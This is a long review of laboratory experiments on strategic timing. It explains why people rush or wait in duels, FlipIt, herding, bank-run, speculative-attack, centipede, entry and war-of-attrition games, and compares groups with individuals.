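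When players in one pool met only players from another, the pools moved toward an equilibrium without randomness, in which one side plays hawk and the other gives way. The outcome was very unequal, but neither side had to guess what the other would do. According to the study's *Online Appendices* (2023), about half of the players mostly kept to one strategy, and about a tenth of players switched in an average second. The near-perfect mix in the single pool therefore came partly from differences between people, not just from individuals varying their own behavior.

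A researcher who pooled one shot from each of 100 duelists might find the density 1/(4t³) even if no player randomized. To find out whether individuals randomize, the researcher would need to observe many duels per person and check whether each shot could be predicted from the earlier ones.

### Guessing a hidden rhythm

The security game FlipIt comes closest to a laboratory test of hidden timing. Two players compete for a resource, such as a computer account, that pays whoever controls it. Either can seize control at any moment by paying for a move called a flip, but neither can see who is in control. A player who flips while already in control wastes the cost. Security specialists use the game to study how often to change passwords or replace encryption keys when intruders try to stay hidden.

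Grossklags and Reitter (2014), in *How Task Familiarity and Cognitive Predispositions Impact Behavior in a Security Game*, tested FlipIt online with 456 people, who played 2,736 rounds in total, each lasting 20 seconds. Their opponent was a computer that flipped at a fixed interval of one to five seconds within each round. The interval and the time of the first flip changed from round to round. After flipping, participants learned who had been in control since their last flip. They earned more the further their score exceeded the computer's, and a tie paid 10 cents.

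Precise timing is very valuable in this game. If the computer flips every four seconds, a participant who always flips 0.2 seconds after it controls the resource 95 percent of the time. A participant who always flips 0.2 seconds before it pays the same amount for flips but has control only 5 percent of the time. Someone who is unsure of the computer's rhythm should therefore aim to flip slightly late.

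People improved with practice. Grossklags and Reitter put the gain at about 2 cents per round, but their regression also shows that older participants gained less. For a participant of average age and a typical attitude to risk, the estimates imply a gain of about 0.4 cents per round, or 2 cents from the practice round to the last. The computer used a new rhythm each time, so people must have become better at finding a rhythm or at using the controls.

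Players also did better with more information. Those who saw only the result of their latest flip, and had to remember the rest, earned about 1.9 cents less per round than those who saw a timeline of all moves up to that flip. People who said they enjoyed thinking hard did slightly better overall, although without the timeline this advantage appeared only after some practice.

These results show that people can learn to find a regular hidden rhythm within a few short rounds, but not that they can hide their own, because the computer never adapted. A participant who flipped at regular intervals was not penalized, whereas a real intruder would have learned when to strike. An opponent that searched for patterns would test unpredictability directly and give people a reason to randomize that most card games do not provide.

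### From cards to dates

Experiments on races, clock games and FlipIt provide direct evidence on hidden timing, but none required players to make the timing of their own moves unpredictable. Any conclusion about whether people can do so is extrapolated from games with cards and prizes.

There are good reasons to expect the main failures to carry over from card games to timing games. In the equilibrium of both, players must be indifferent among the options they use, so they have little incentive to get the proportions right. A player who has just fired late and lost may fire early next time, as card players react to earlier rounds, and a rival who notices this can exploit it.

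The details are less certain, because dates differ from cards in two ways that could matter. First, dates have a natural order, so people may think in terms of early, middle and late. If Wolff's participants are a guide, some duelists would expect others to fire in the middle of the duel and would avoid firing then themselves. Second, the middle date, 0.5, is the solution to the noisy duel and an obvious choice for anyone who wants even odds, so shots might bunch there instead. The card experiments do not show which tendency would be stronger.

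A duelist who draws a random date of 0.8 must also hold fire for most of the duel, knowing that the rival may already have fired or be about to. Players in a live duel might abandon such late dates, much as players in live clock games sold early. Typing in a date beforehand, as Ruffle and Volij's students did, would remove this pressure.

Such an experiment would have to judge players differently from one on noisy duels, where firing at the wrong stage is an identifiable mistake. In a silent duel, a single shot at 0.4, 0.6 or 0.9 does equally well against the equilibrium plan, and only a shot before 1/3 loses money against it. Any other departure from equilibrium would appear only over many duels, as dates that cluster too tightly or follow a pattern that the rival could learn.

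## How people respond when they see others move

A player in a silent duel has to guess what the rival has done, but companies, investors and bank customers can often watch each other act. In the clock games, sellers followed one another much faster when sales were visible, but the reason is unclear. Each sale revealed that somebody thought the price was too high, and it also took one of the three good places. Some sellers may simply have copied what they saw.

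These explanations predict different behavior. If a move matters because it reveals information, people should follow a well-informed mover and ignore one who is guessing. If it matters because it takes a place, people should hurry even when the mover knows nothing. People who merely copy should follow even when they have nothing to learn and nothing to lose by waiting. Copying is easy to confuse with a sensible response, such as that of the duelists who fired later after meeting a late-firing rival.

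People also have a reason to wait, because late movers can learn from watching early movers what those movers know. But if everybody waits, nobody learns anything.

### Waiting for others to guess

In *The Right Choice at the Right Time*, Sgroi (2000) had 54 people play a guessing game in groups of nine. One bag held two red balls and one white, and another held two white and one red. Sgroi emptied one bag, chosen at random, into an urn. Each person privately drew a ball, put it back and drew again. Drawing two red balls meant an 80 percent chance that the urn held the balls from the mostly red bag, while drawing one of each color left the odds even.

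Every minute, each player wrote down "red", "white" or "wait", and Sgroi posted the guesses on a board. A correct guess earned £3.50 in the first minute and 25 pence less for each minute of delay. Sgroi predicted that people who drew two matching balls would guess at once, and that people with a mixed draw would wait one minute and then follow the majority. Ninety percent of decisions came in the predicted minute and 99 percent came no more than a minute late.

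The prediction for people with matching balls appears to be wrong, though. Sgroi calculated that waiting would cost them 20 pence and gain them half a penny. But if the eight others follow the rule, a player who waits can infer their draws from their guesses, and so effectively sees 18 balls instead of two. A player with two reds would then guess correctly about 93 percent of the time instead of 80 percent, and would earn £3.04 on average instead of £2.80. A player with a mixed draw would earn £2.96 instead of £1.75.

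Guessing at once with matching balls and waiting otherwise is not an equilibrium, because if everyone else follows this rule, even a player with matching balls does better by waiting. In equilibrium, people with matching balls would sometimes wait. Those who guessed at once gave up about 24 pence. The experiment shows that people wait when they know nothing, but not that they recognize how much they could learn by waiting when they already know something.

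Following the majority can also lead a whole group to the wrong answer if the first few people to guess draw misleading balls. This happened on four days of the experiment. On two of those days, Sgroi told players the correct answer after every game, and their average departure from the predicted timing rose from 0.06 minutes to about 0.4 after the group had gone wrong. On the other two days, players did not learn the answer between games, and the departure stayed at 0.11 minutes or less.

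Sgroi suggests that people overestimate the chance of a rare event they have just experienced. The evidence comes from only two groups, and some of the extra delay may have been sensible, since even players with strong signals could gain by waiting.

### Failing to see how much there is to learn

Ivanov, Levin and Peck (2012), in *Behavioral Biases in Endogenous-Timing Herding Games*, varied how much people could learn by waiting. They had 270 students at Ohio State University choose whether and when to invest in a project that was equally likely to return 10 or nothing. Each student had an investment cost of either 3.5 or 6.5 and received a private hint that was right 70 percent of the time. Each round, students saw how many others had already invested, and profits shrank by 10 percent. One student's investment did not affect another's profit, so the only good reason to watch the others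 was to learn from them.

Suppose there are two investors, each with a cost of 6.5. An investor with a good hint earns 0.5 on average by investing at once. If both have good hints, the project succeeds 84 percent of the time, so investing is worth 1.95, or 1.75 after one round of delay. The other investor has a good hint with probability 58 percent. If investors with good hints invest immediately with probability q, waiting is worth 0.58 × q × 1.75. This equals 0.5 when q is 0.49, so in equilibrium they invest immediately 49 percent of the time.

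An investor who can watch nine others learns much more by waiting, and the share falls to 7 percent. Investors with high costs should also wait more when some of the others have low costs, because low-cost investors have more reason to invest at once. The table shows how often investors with good hints invested in the first round.

| Investor's cost | Costs in the group | Two players, equilibrium | Two players, observed | Ten players, equilibrium | Ten players, observed |
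|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | All high | 49% | 38% | 7% | 39% |
| High | Mixed | 0% | 35% | 0% | 35% |
| Low | All low | 100% | 78% | 75% | 79% |
| Low | Mixed | 100% | 77% | 100% | 68% |

Students with low costs invested more often than students with high costs, as they should, but neither group size nor the others' costs made a statistically significant difference. Given the other students' actual choices, students with high costs in groups of two earned about the same whether they invested at once or waited. In groups of ten where all costs were high, investing at once earned 0.56 less than waiting, or about 28 cents. Students invested at once almost equally often in both cases, so they moved too early in the large groups.

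Students who did wait responded too weakly to what they saw. In the group of ten with high costs, the best reply for an investor with a good hint was to invest once two others had done so, but such investors became more likely than not to invest only after about six had. In the two-player games, an investor with a bad hint and a low cost should always follow if the other player invests, because the two hints cancel out and the project is still worth its cost, but only about half did. About a quarter of investors with good hints and high costs invested after seeing the other player hold back, when they should have stayed out.

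Risk aversion can't explain why people ignored the size of the group, though it could make them slow to follow. Ivanov and colleagues also found that students who invested less often in the first round were no more cautious than others in the second. Their earlier analysis of the two-player games suggested that people use rules of thumb rather than calculate the value of waiting.

In a 2005 experiment by Ziegelmeyer and co-authors, two people each received a whole number between −4 and 4 and had to guess whether the sum was positive. In equilibrium, a person with 4 or −4 guesses in the first round, one with 3 or −3 in the second, and so on, so the round of a guess reveals the size of the number. In practice, people with 3s and people with 4s commonly guessed in the first round, which made their timing less informative.

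### Paying for a place in line

In these investment games, players who wait lose only a little time, but a depositor who waits during a bank run may find that the money is gone.

In *Who runs first to the bank?*, Kiss, Rodriguez-Lara and Rosa-Garcia (2018) had 312 people play a bank run game in groups of three. One depositor needed cash and had to withdraw, while the other two could withdraw or leave their money in the bank. The first two people to withdraw received 50 units each, and a third received 20. If both depositors with a choice left their money in the bank, they received 70 each, but if only one did, that depositor received 30. Beforehand, each depositor could bid up to 20 units for an early place in line and kept whatever they did not bid.

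If depositors can't see what the others do, both staying and running are equilibria, and a person who expects a run should pay for an early place in line. If decisions are visible, a depositor who leaves money in the bank shows the other that staying is safe. Nobody runs in the only equilibrium, so nobody should pay for an early place.

Visibility made almost no difference to the bids. Depositors who had a choice bid 7.25 units on average when decisions were hidden and 7.15 when they were visible, and almost 90 percent bid something in both cases. They did, however, expect visibility to reduce runs. When asked to imagine themselves as the depositor who had to withdraw, 18 percent expected both of the others to run if decisions were hidden, compared with 6 percent if they were visible.

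When decisions were visible, some bids came from confusion. Seventeen percent of participants said that they would withdraw from last place, where staying always pays more, and they bid 8.8 units on average, compared with 6.8 for the rest. Others seem to have bid for an early place to set a reassuring example. Those who would leave their money in the bank if they were first in line bid 7.5 units, compared with 5.7 for those who would withdraw.

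*Who withdraws first?* (Kiss, Rodriguez-Lara and Rosa-Garcia, 2022), the published version of the study, strengthens this interpretation. People who expected a run paid to arrive early whether decisions were hidden or visible, but they withdrew when decisions were hidden and kept their money in the bank when decisions were visible. The 2018 draft had found no link between expecting a run and bidding under hidden decisions, so the finding for hidden decisions depends on the analysis. In both versions, average effort to arrive early was similar whether or not decisions were visible, but people's motives differed, so arrival times alone would not have revealed the effect of visibility.

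### Joining an attack

In a bank run, each withdrawal changes what the other depositors can earn, as well as what they know. Each trade does the same in a speculative attack, in which traders bet against a currency to force a government to devalue it. An attack succeeds only if enough traders join, so every new attacker makes joining more attractive to the rest.

In *Speculative Attacks*, Cheung and Friedman (2008) studied how people respond to each other's moves in groups of 4 to 11 students. The students could join or leave an attack at any moment during a 90-second period. A student who stayed out earned money at a steady rate, while an attacker earned nothing until the attack succeeded, when everyone then attacking received a bonus. The number of attackers needed fell over time to imitate a government's weakening defenses.

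A player whose participation would not yet be enough does best to let others bear the cost of attacking. When only one more attacker is needed, the incentive reverses for several players at once, and those who hesitate miss the bonus. A game can therefore change from a waiting contest into a race within seconds.

In Cheung and Friedman's experiment, attacks succeeded in 233 of the 344 periods in which they were possible. The experiment varied whether players could see the current number of attackers and the number needed. When players could see both, over 70 percent of attacks had succeeded by the time the required share fell to three quarters of the players, compared with about 20 percent when they could see neither. With both visible, a player's estimated chance of joining in the next half second was about 12 percent if joining would complete the attack, 8 percent if one more attacker would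 still be needed, and less than 1 percent if at least seven more would be needed.

In some periods, one player counted as three or five attackers. Such a player made attacks succeed sooner, but usually joined later than the others. Waiting makes sense for a player who can complete an attack alone when it is still several attackers short.

Visible moves don't always help people coordinate. Duffy and Ochs (2012), in *Equilibrium selection in static and dynamic entry games*, had groups of ten choose between a sure payment and a venture that paid a prize only if enough people entered. In one version everyone chose once, and in another they had ten rounds to enter and could see how many people already had. People began to enter at similar prizes in both versions, although in theory early entrants should draw in the rest and make people willing to enter for smaller prizes than in the one-shot version.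 This may be because entry was final. Players in Cheung and Friedman's game could attack for a few seconds to encourage others and then withdraw at little cost, but early entrants in this game could not leave if too few others followed.

### Bunching without following

Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014), in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, proved that a race can by itself lead several companies to launch similar products at about the same time, a pattern observers often attribute to copying or learning. In their model, identical firms decide when to invest in a new technology. The cost falls over time, and each investor's profit falls as more firms invest. Every firm knows all of this from the start, so firms learn nothing from each other's investments, and each investment makes investing less attractive to the rest.

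Two firms never invest at the same time. The first invests earlier to have a period as the only supplier. The second then has no rival left to preempt, so it waits until the cost has fallen far enough.

With three firms, there is also a race for second place, which pushes the second investment earlier if second place is much better than third. A firm that wants the market to itself would have to invest earlier still, at a higher cost and for a shorter monopoly. If a monopoly is not much more profitable than sharing the market with one rival, no firm finds investing that early worthwhile, and the first two invest together.

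In one example, the technology costs 20,000 at first and about 21 percent less each year, and the interest rate is 10 percent. A firm earns 440 per year while it is the only investor and 150 once all three have invested. The table shows when the firms invest, as calculated from the paper's formulas, for two levels of the profit a firm earns while exactly two have invested.

| Yearly profit of each firm with two investors | First investment | Second investment | Third investment |
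|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | Year 10.5 | Year 12.4 | Year 15.9 |
| 300 | Year 11.0 | Year 11.0 | Year 15.9 |

The first two investments coincide once this profit exceeds about 280. Larger groups can produce larger clusters, and at any stage except the last.

Studies found that banks were quicker to install cash machines, and grocery stores to install optical scanners, after rivals had done so. The researchers attributed this to spillovers or information, but Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler offer preemption as a simpler explanation. Their theorem doesn't prove that these firms were racing, but it means that timing alone cannot show that they were learning from one another. Data on profits would help, since a race produces clusters of adoptions only when consecutive places in the order are worth similar amounts.

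### Telling the explanations apart

Experiments that compare hidden with visible moves show whether seeing others move affects people's behavior, but they rarely show why. The treatments that come closest to separating the explanations keep what people see the same and change what a move means.

Ivanov and colleagues varied the cost of investing in groups of ten students. If everyone has a low cost, most people with good hints should invest in the first round, so seeing only three investments should discourage a low-cost investor with a good hint who waited. If half the group has high costs and tends to hold back, three investments should encourage that investor. Given the students' actual choices, the best reply was to invest after seeing at least four investments in the first case but only two in the second. In both cases, students became more likely than not to invest after seeing about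 three.

Players evidently counted how many others had invested without considering who those investors were likely to be. But they also used their own hints. In two-player games where everyone had a high cost, 66 percent of players with good hints followed the other player's investment, compared with 16 percent of those with bad hints. Scarcity cannot explain either result, because players did not compete for places.

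In the speculative attack games, an attack gets equally closer to success if one more player joins or if the number of attackers needed falls by one. The regressions imply that, when players could see both, an extra attacker made others more likely to join, while a lower requirement had almost no effect. This looks like copying, but players may also have reasonably expected a growing attack to keep growing, and they could learn nothing from a lower requirement about whether others were willing to act.

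A variation on the clock game could better separate the explanations. A computer could sell at a random moment, and everybody would know that the moment was random. This sale would take one of the three places without revealing anything about the price, so any rush that followed would come from scarcity or copying. If the computer's sale also left all three places open, a rush could come only from copying.

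## When people wait longer than theory predicts

In the clock game, sellers rushed once they saw a sale. But in preemption games in which everyone would earn more if everyone waited, seeing rivals' moves can lead players to wait far longer than the equilibrium predicts, provided they can respond before losing much. In the centipede game, people wait even though they cannot respond once a rival ends the game.

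### Passing in the centipede game

McKelvey and Palfrey (1992) ran the classic laboratory test in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*. In their four-turn version, two players, Red and Blue, start with a pot of 40 cents and a pot of 10 cents. Red can either take the larger pot, which ends the game and leaves Blue the smaller one, or pass, which doubles both pots and gives Blue the same choice.

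| Turn | Who decides | Red's payoff if the decider takes | Blue's payoff if the decider takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| 2 | Blue | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| 3 | Red | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| 4 | Blue | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| Nobody takes | | $6.40 | $1.60 |

At turn 4, Blue earns $3.20 by taking and $1.60 by passing, so Blue takes. Red foresees this at turn 3 and takes $1.60 rather than end up with $0.80. Blue foresees that at turn 2 and takes $0.80 rather than $0.40. Red should therefore take $0.40 at turn 1, since passing would bring only $0.20. The players then earn $0.50 in total, although they would have earned $8.00 if both had passed at every turn.

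Few people play this way. According to EconPort, an economics teaching site, Red took the money on the first turn in 7 percent of the four-turn games, 1 percent of the six-turn games and 15 percent of the games with higher payoffs. *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), an article in Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science*, reports that only one of the 138 students took the money at every opportunity. The chance of taking rose with each turn, and most four-turn games ended after one or two passes. Nine students passed even at turn 4, which halved their own payoff.

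Those nine gave money away, but passing early in the game was usually the right choice. If Red passes at turn 1, Red loses 20 cents if Blue takes next and gains $1.20 if Blue also passes, because Red can then take $1.60. Passing is therefore profitable on average if Blue passes more than one time in seven. The threshold is the same at turns 2 and 3, because all the payoffs double from one turn to the next. Most students passed on their first move, well above that threshold, so passing early was the best reply even though it meant waiting longer than the equilibrium predicts. One student who passed early went home with $75, whereas a student who took the money on the first turn of all ten games would have earned $7, including $3 for showing up.

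McKelvey and Palfrey first explained the passing by altruism. If a few players are known to pass out of kindness, a selfish player gains by passing too, either because the opponent may be kind or because the opponent may mistake the selfish player for a kind one. Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey (1996) tested this in *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games* by removing the shared gain from passing. The two pots began equal, and each pass moved a quarter of the smaller pot into the larger one. Because passing made the split less equal without increasing the total, a kind player had no reason to pass.

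More than half of these games still went past the first turn, although players took the money much sooner than when the pots grew. A player who passes gets 25 percent less than an equal share if the opponent then takes, but can take 44 percent more than an equal share if the opponent also passes. Passing is therefore profitable only if the opponent passes more than 36 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent in the original game.

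The researchers then proposed a model in which people sometimes make mistakes, make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones, and all know this. A player may therefore pass, hoping that the opponent will make a mistake. The model fit the data from both experiments without assuming that any players were altruistic.

An inability to reason backward seems to matter less. *Exploring the capability to reason backwards*, by Brosig-Koch, Heinrich and Helbach, describes a 2011 field experiment by Levitt and co-authors in which chess players played both the centipede game and a race to 100. In the race, players take turns adding small numbers, and they can solve the game by working back from the end. Skill in the race had no systematic relationship to when a player stopped in the centipede game.

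Waiting in the centipede game tends to decline with repetition, though. In McKelvey and Palfrey's sessions, later games ended sooner, as people who had lost a pot began to take earlier. In 2006, Ryan Murphy, Amnon Rapoport and James Parco studied a real-time version for larger groups in *The breakdown of cooperation in iterative real-time trust dilemmas*. As the title indicates, waiting broke down with repetition there too.

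### Cooperating until the last few seconds

In the early 1990s, US airlines began using a shared computer system that let them change fares quickly and watch rivals' fares. The US Department of Justice said the system helped airlines keep prices high, costing consumers up to $2 billion. *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012) uses the case to introduce an experiment on whether quick reactions help people cooperate.

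In one experiment, pairs of students played the prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds at a time. Each student could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment and saw the other's switches immediately. While both cooperated, each earned points at a rate of 10 per minute. While only one did, the defector earned at a rate of 14 or 18, depending on the version, and the cooperator earned nothing. While both defected, each earned at a rate of 4 or 8. Once both are cooperating, this becomes a preemption game, because each wants to defect just before the other does. If reactions take any time at all, players in equilibrium defect in the first second.

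In practice, the median pair cooperated for 81 to 93 percent of the minute, depending on the payoffs. The computer chose the starting positions at random, and the median pair that didn't start with mutual cooperation reached it in about 3 seconds. Cooperation typically lasted until the final few seconds. When one student defected earlier, the other defected too after about 0.6 seconds, and most of those who defected first soon returned to cooperating. The students met a new partner every minute, so they were not protecting a relationship. Cooperation did not collapse with practice, as passing did in the centipede game. These figures come from the last 20 of 32 rounds.

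Other students could change their choices only at fixed points. When they made a single choice for the whole minute, cooperation was almost absent. With eight decision points, the median cooperation rate was 25 percent overall, but it ranged from 75 percent in the version most favorable to cooperation to zero in both versions where mutual defection paid 8.

In further sessions, the same students played with 2, 4, 8, 15, 30 and 60 decision points per minute, at payoffs of 18 for a lone defector and 4 for mutual defection. Cooperation never got started with two or four decision points, but rose steadily with more and came close to the continuous-time rate at 60. Friedman and Oprea had derived a formula in which, at these payoffs, the cooperation rate falls by about 4.2 percentage points for every 1 percent of the minute a player needs to respond. The formula gives zero for two and four decision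 points, 47 percent for eight, 72 for fifteen, 86 for thirty and 93 for sixty, and the observed medians stayed close to it.

The formula compares the loss from defecting too early with the loss from defecting too late. Suppose the rival plans to defect at second 50. A player who defects at second 20 loses about 2.9 points compared with the best reply, because both players then earn 4 instead of 10 for half a minute. A player who never defects first loses only during the time it takes to respond. With a reaction time of 0.6 seconds, this loss is about 0.12 points, or less than a cent, whether the rival defects at second 30, 50 or 55.

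A player with no idea when the rival will defect therefore loses almost nothing by waiting. The loss when the rival defects first grows in proportion to the response time. It is 1.5 points with eight decision points and 6 points with two, more than half of what a player earns from a full minute of cooperation.

### An entry game with and without a reaction lag

In the prisoner's dilemma, players do best jointly by cooperating until the end, so sustained cooperation could also reflect a crude habit. Calford and Oprea used a game in which two firms decide when to enter a market and do best jointly by entering partway through. If they enter together, each earns 120(1 − t) − 100(1 − t)² points, where t is the share of the round that has passed. This payoff is 20 points at the start, 32 when a fifth of the round has passed and a maximum of 36 at two fifths, and then it declines. If one firm enters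 first, it earns more and the other earns less, and the gap widens until the second firm enters.

Suppose the rival can respond with no delay. If a player enters when a fifth of the round has passed, hoping to have the market alone, the rival enters at the same instant. Both then earn 32 points instead of the 36 they would have earned by waiting, so entering early brings no advantage. Waiting is also safe for the rival, because joining at once limits the loss to those 4 points, and the rival would have lost the same amount by planning to enter at that moment.

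Without a lag, any shared entry time up to two fifths of the round is an equilibrium, but Leo Simon and Maxwell Stinchcombe argued in 1989 that players should settle on the latest one. A plan to wait until two fifths, and to join at once if the rival enters earlier, never earns less than a plan to enter sooner, and it earns more whenever the rival also waits.

Now suppose that players need half a second to respond to a rival's entry in a 60-second round. If both plan to enter at second 24, a player who enters just before then has the market alone for half a second and earns about 39 points instead of 36. The rival can foresee this and enter slightly earlier, and so on. In equilibrium, both enter at the start of the round, however short the lag.

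Human reactions always take time, so nobody had been able to test the version in which players respond without a lag. Calford and Oprea's (2017) *Supplement to “Continuity, Inertia, and Strategic Uncertainty”* reproduces the instructions that explained their solution to the players. When either player entered, the clock stopped for five seconds, about ten times as long as players needed to react. If the other player pressed the space bar during the pause, the software treated both entries as simultaneous.

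The full study is in Calford (2016), a doctoral thesis. In it, 274 students at the University of British Columbia played 30 rounds each, with a new opponent every round. In one version, the one-minute round was divided into 15 four-second steps, and players learned of an entry only when the step was over. In another, the clock froze after an entry. Three more versions kept natural reaction times but ran the same round in 10, 60 or 280 seconds. A half-second reaction takes up 5 percent of the shortest round and 0.2 percent of the longest.

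With four-second steps, almost everyone entered in the first step, as in equilibrium. But with the frozen clock, nearly everyone waited until about two fifths of the round had passed. The other versions fell in between, and people waited longer as the lag shrank.

| Version | Reaction lag, share of the round | Median entry time, share of the round | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-second round | 5% | 2% | 0% |
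| 60-second round | 0.8% | 19% | 0% |
| 280-second round | 0.2% | 33% | 0% |
| 60-second round, frozen clock | 0% | 39% | Any time up to 40% |

These medians include a correction for censoring. The 10-second and 280-second rounds differ in lag, but the slower rounds also give people more time to think. The two 60-second versions allow the same amount of time, and removing the lag there doubled the median waiting time.

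### Why a longer lag makes the rival's plans matter more

The equilibrium changes completely as soon as there is any lag, but people's behavior changed gradually. Players' uncertainty about whether the rival is about to enter can explain this. The next table uses Calford's payoff formula to calculate the payoffs at stake a tenth of the way through the round. It assumes a half-second reaction time and two possible rivals, one who enters now and one who waits until two fifths of the round has passed. A player earns 36 points by waiting with the patient rival and 27 by entering at the same time as the rival.

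| Version | Points for entering now if the rival waits | Points for waiting if the rival enters now | How likely the rival must be to wait for waiting to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen clock | 27.0 | 27.0 | Any chance is enough |
| 280-second round | 27.8 | 26.9 | 1% |
| 60-second round | 30.8 | 26.7 | 6% |
| 10-second round | 49.5 | 25.2 | No chance is enough |

With a frozen clock, a player can ignore the rival's intentions, because they lose nothing by waiting even if the rival is impatient. As the lag grows, a player loses more by being beaten and gains more by beating the rival, so they must be more confident that the rival will wait before waiting too. In the 10-second round, entering is better even if the rival is certain to wait.

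As a round goes on, a player also needs more confidence that the rival will keep waiting to justify waiting, since there is less left to gain. In the 60-second version, the required confidence is 6 percent after a tenth of the round and passes 50 percent after a fifth, almost exactly when the median player entered. It passes 50 percent at 31 percent of the way through the 280-second version, where the median player entered at 33 percent, and at the very start of the 10-second version. People entered at about the time when waiting began to require better than even odds that the rival would wait too.

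Calford reports that an older decision rule fits the medians even more closely. A player who follows it chooses the entry time that minimizes the largest possible regret, which is the gap between what the player earned and what the best choice against the same rival would have earned. A player who enters early may regret not waiting longer against a patient rival, and one who enters late may regret not entering just before the rival did.

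The researchers chose this rule after seeing the data, so its close fit is weak evidence by itself. They tested it better with two additional treatments that cut the reward for being first by about two thirds. This cut doesn't change the equilibrium with four-second steps or with a frozen clock. The regret rule predicts that median entry will move from the start of the round to a fifth of the way through with steps, and stay at two fifths of the way through with the frozen clock. The observed medians matched both predictions.

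The players did not move toward equilibrium over the 30 rounds, perhaps because of censoring, since a player who enters first doesn't see how long the rivals would have waited. Someone who always enters a fifth of the way through the round can't rule out that some rivals would have waited until two fifths, so that player still has a reason to wait that long. In the centipede game, by contrast, a player who passes once too often sees the opponent take the pot.

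### Wars of attrition

If people simply liked to put off decisions, they would also hold out too long in a war of attrition. Oprea and colleagues tested this with nearly 200 students in the overcrowded-market experiment described earlier. Two firms each earned 100 points per second while they shared a market, and a firm left alone earned 400. Each firm paid a private cost per second, drawn at random from 95 to 405 in half of the sessions and from 40 to 460 in the other half. A firm with a cost of 250 lost 150 points per second while it shared the market and gained 150 once its rival left. A firm that left could not return. The round had a 1 percent chance of ending each second.

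In equilibrium, a firm leaves when the loss from staying one more second equals the chance that the rival leaves in that second times the expected gain from being alone in the market. Firms with higher costs lose more by staying and gain less by winning, so they leave sooner. The researchers' equation implies that a firm with a cost of 250 should leave after about 30 seconds when the range of costs is narrow and after about 23 seconds when it is wide. In the wide range, the rival has a one in seven chance of having a cost below 100, in which case it makes a profit even in a shared market and never leaves.

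The students came close to the equilibrium. In the second half of each session, the higher-cost firm left first in 76 percent of pairs and the lower-cost firm in 18 percent. In the rest, the round ended before either firm left. When the costs were far apart, the higher-cost firm left first nearly every time. The median difference between actual and equilibrium exit times was zero. As predicted, firms left sooner when the range of costs was wide.

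Most median exit times in the data would have cost a player less than 5 percent of expected earnings against an equilibrium rival, so the exact fit partly reflects errors in both directions that cancel out. The researchers also looked only at rounds long enough for the predicted exit to occur. But there is no sign that people systematically stayed too long, and in Hörisch and Kirchkamp's war of attrition, live players gave up somewhat too soon.

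### What separates waiting from rushing

Waiting costs players money in a war of attrition, whereas in the entry game it earns money for both players. A shared gain from waiting therefore seems to be necessary for people to wait longer than equilibrium predicts, but it is not enough. The table compares games from this section with the race for a single prize, where investors would also have earned more on average if they had all waited.

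| Game | Do all gain if all wait? | Can a player answer the first move? | Players | Private costs? | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, continuous time | Yes | Yes, in about 0.6 seconds | 2 | No | Cooperated until the last seconds |
| Entry game, frozen clock | Yes | Yes, at once | 2 | No | Waited until the best joint moment |
| Entry game, 10-second round | Yes | Only after 5% of the round | 2 | No | Entered almost at once |
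| Centipede game | Yes | No | 2 | No | Passed, but less with practice |
| Race for a single prize | Yes | No | 3 | Yes | Invested early, and earlier with practice |
| War of attrition | No | No | 2 | Yes | Left close to the equilibrium time |

Seeing rivals' moves helps people wait only if they can still counter those moves. In the entry game, responding immediately cancels the first mover's advantage. In the clock game, sellers could not undo a rival's sale by responding to it, so seeing rivals' sales made them hurry. In the race for a single prize, seeing rivals' moves would not have helped, because the first investment ended the contest.

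Whether a reaction counts as fast depends on how much a rival can gain before it comes. The same half-second delay made waiting hopeless in a 10-second round but did almost no harm in a 280-second one. Firms that need months to respond may still be able to wait if a head start of a few months is worth little, while traders who respond in milliseconds may be unable to wait if most of the profit goes to whoever is first.

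Private costs probably make it harder for players to wait together. In the entry game, both players had the same payoffs and could see on their screens that the same moment was best for both. Firms with different private costs would prefer different moments, and each would have to guess how long the other was willing to wait. Players had private costs in the race for a single prize, where markups shrank with practice, but that game also had hidden moves and only one winner, so the experiment cannot show how much private costs contributed to the decline.

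In a war of attrition, private costs may instead make behavior more orderly, because they give the higher-cost firm a reason to leave first. Oprea and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment by Marc Bilodeau and co-authors in which three players fought a war of attrition, all knowing one another's payoffs. The player who theory predicted would give in did so only 41 percent of the time.

Waiting is also harder in larger groups, because a single impatient player can end it for everyone. If each rival independently has a 95 percent chance of waiting, the chance that all of them wait is 95 percent with one rival but 74 percent with six. *Continuous Time and Communication in a Public-Goods Experiment* reports on groups of four who chose how much to contribute to a common fund, either continuously for ten minutes or at ten fixed points. Being able to respond at any moment increased cooperation much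 less than in simpler dilemmas, apparently because the players had trouble coordinating. It helped far more once they could communicate.

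## Teams, experts and high stakes

Nearly all participants in these experiments were students who decided alone and played for a few dollars. In a company or a government, several people usually decide together, many of them have years of experience, and a mistake can cost millions. Only a few experiments have changed any of these conditions, and most of those used the centipede game.

### Groups against individuals

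Bornstein, Kugler and Ziegelmeyer (2004), in *Individual and Group Decisions in the Centipede Game*, had two individuals or two groups of three play against each other. In some games the pile of money grew with each pass, and in others it stayed the same size. In equilibrium, the side that moves first takes the money on the first turn. Neither individuals nor groups always did this, but groups ended the game significantly earlier than individuals.

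Groups might stop sooner because their members care less about what the other side earns, but that can't be the whole explanation, because groups also stopped sooner when the pile stayed constant and passing created nothing to share. Groups may also reason better, since one member who works out the logic can explain it to the rest. If one person in three sees why the game should end early, about 70 percent of three-person groups contain at least one such person.

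Kugler and co-authors later reviewed 25 years of research on groups in strategic games and found that groups quite consistently came closer than individuals to the prediction for rational, selfish players. Individuals stop later than in equilibrium in the centipede game but tend to sell too soon in clock games. A group that reasoned better would therefore stop earlier in the centipede game and sell later in a clock game. Nobody seems to have run a clock game or an investment race with groups.

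Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, compared groups and individuals in a version of the game in which people attack for fear of being attacked. Individuals and three-person groups faced each other in all four combinations. Attacks were most common when a group faced a single person. The researchers suggest this may be because the two sides' attacks were not equally effective and the imbalance was itself threatening. They had expected the most attacks against groups, because earlier studies had found that people are more fearful when they face a group. The result shows how often people attacked, but not whether groups attacked sooner.

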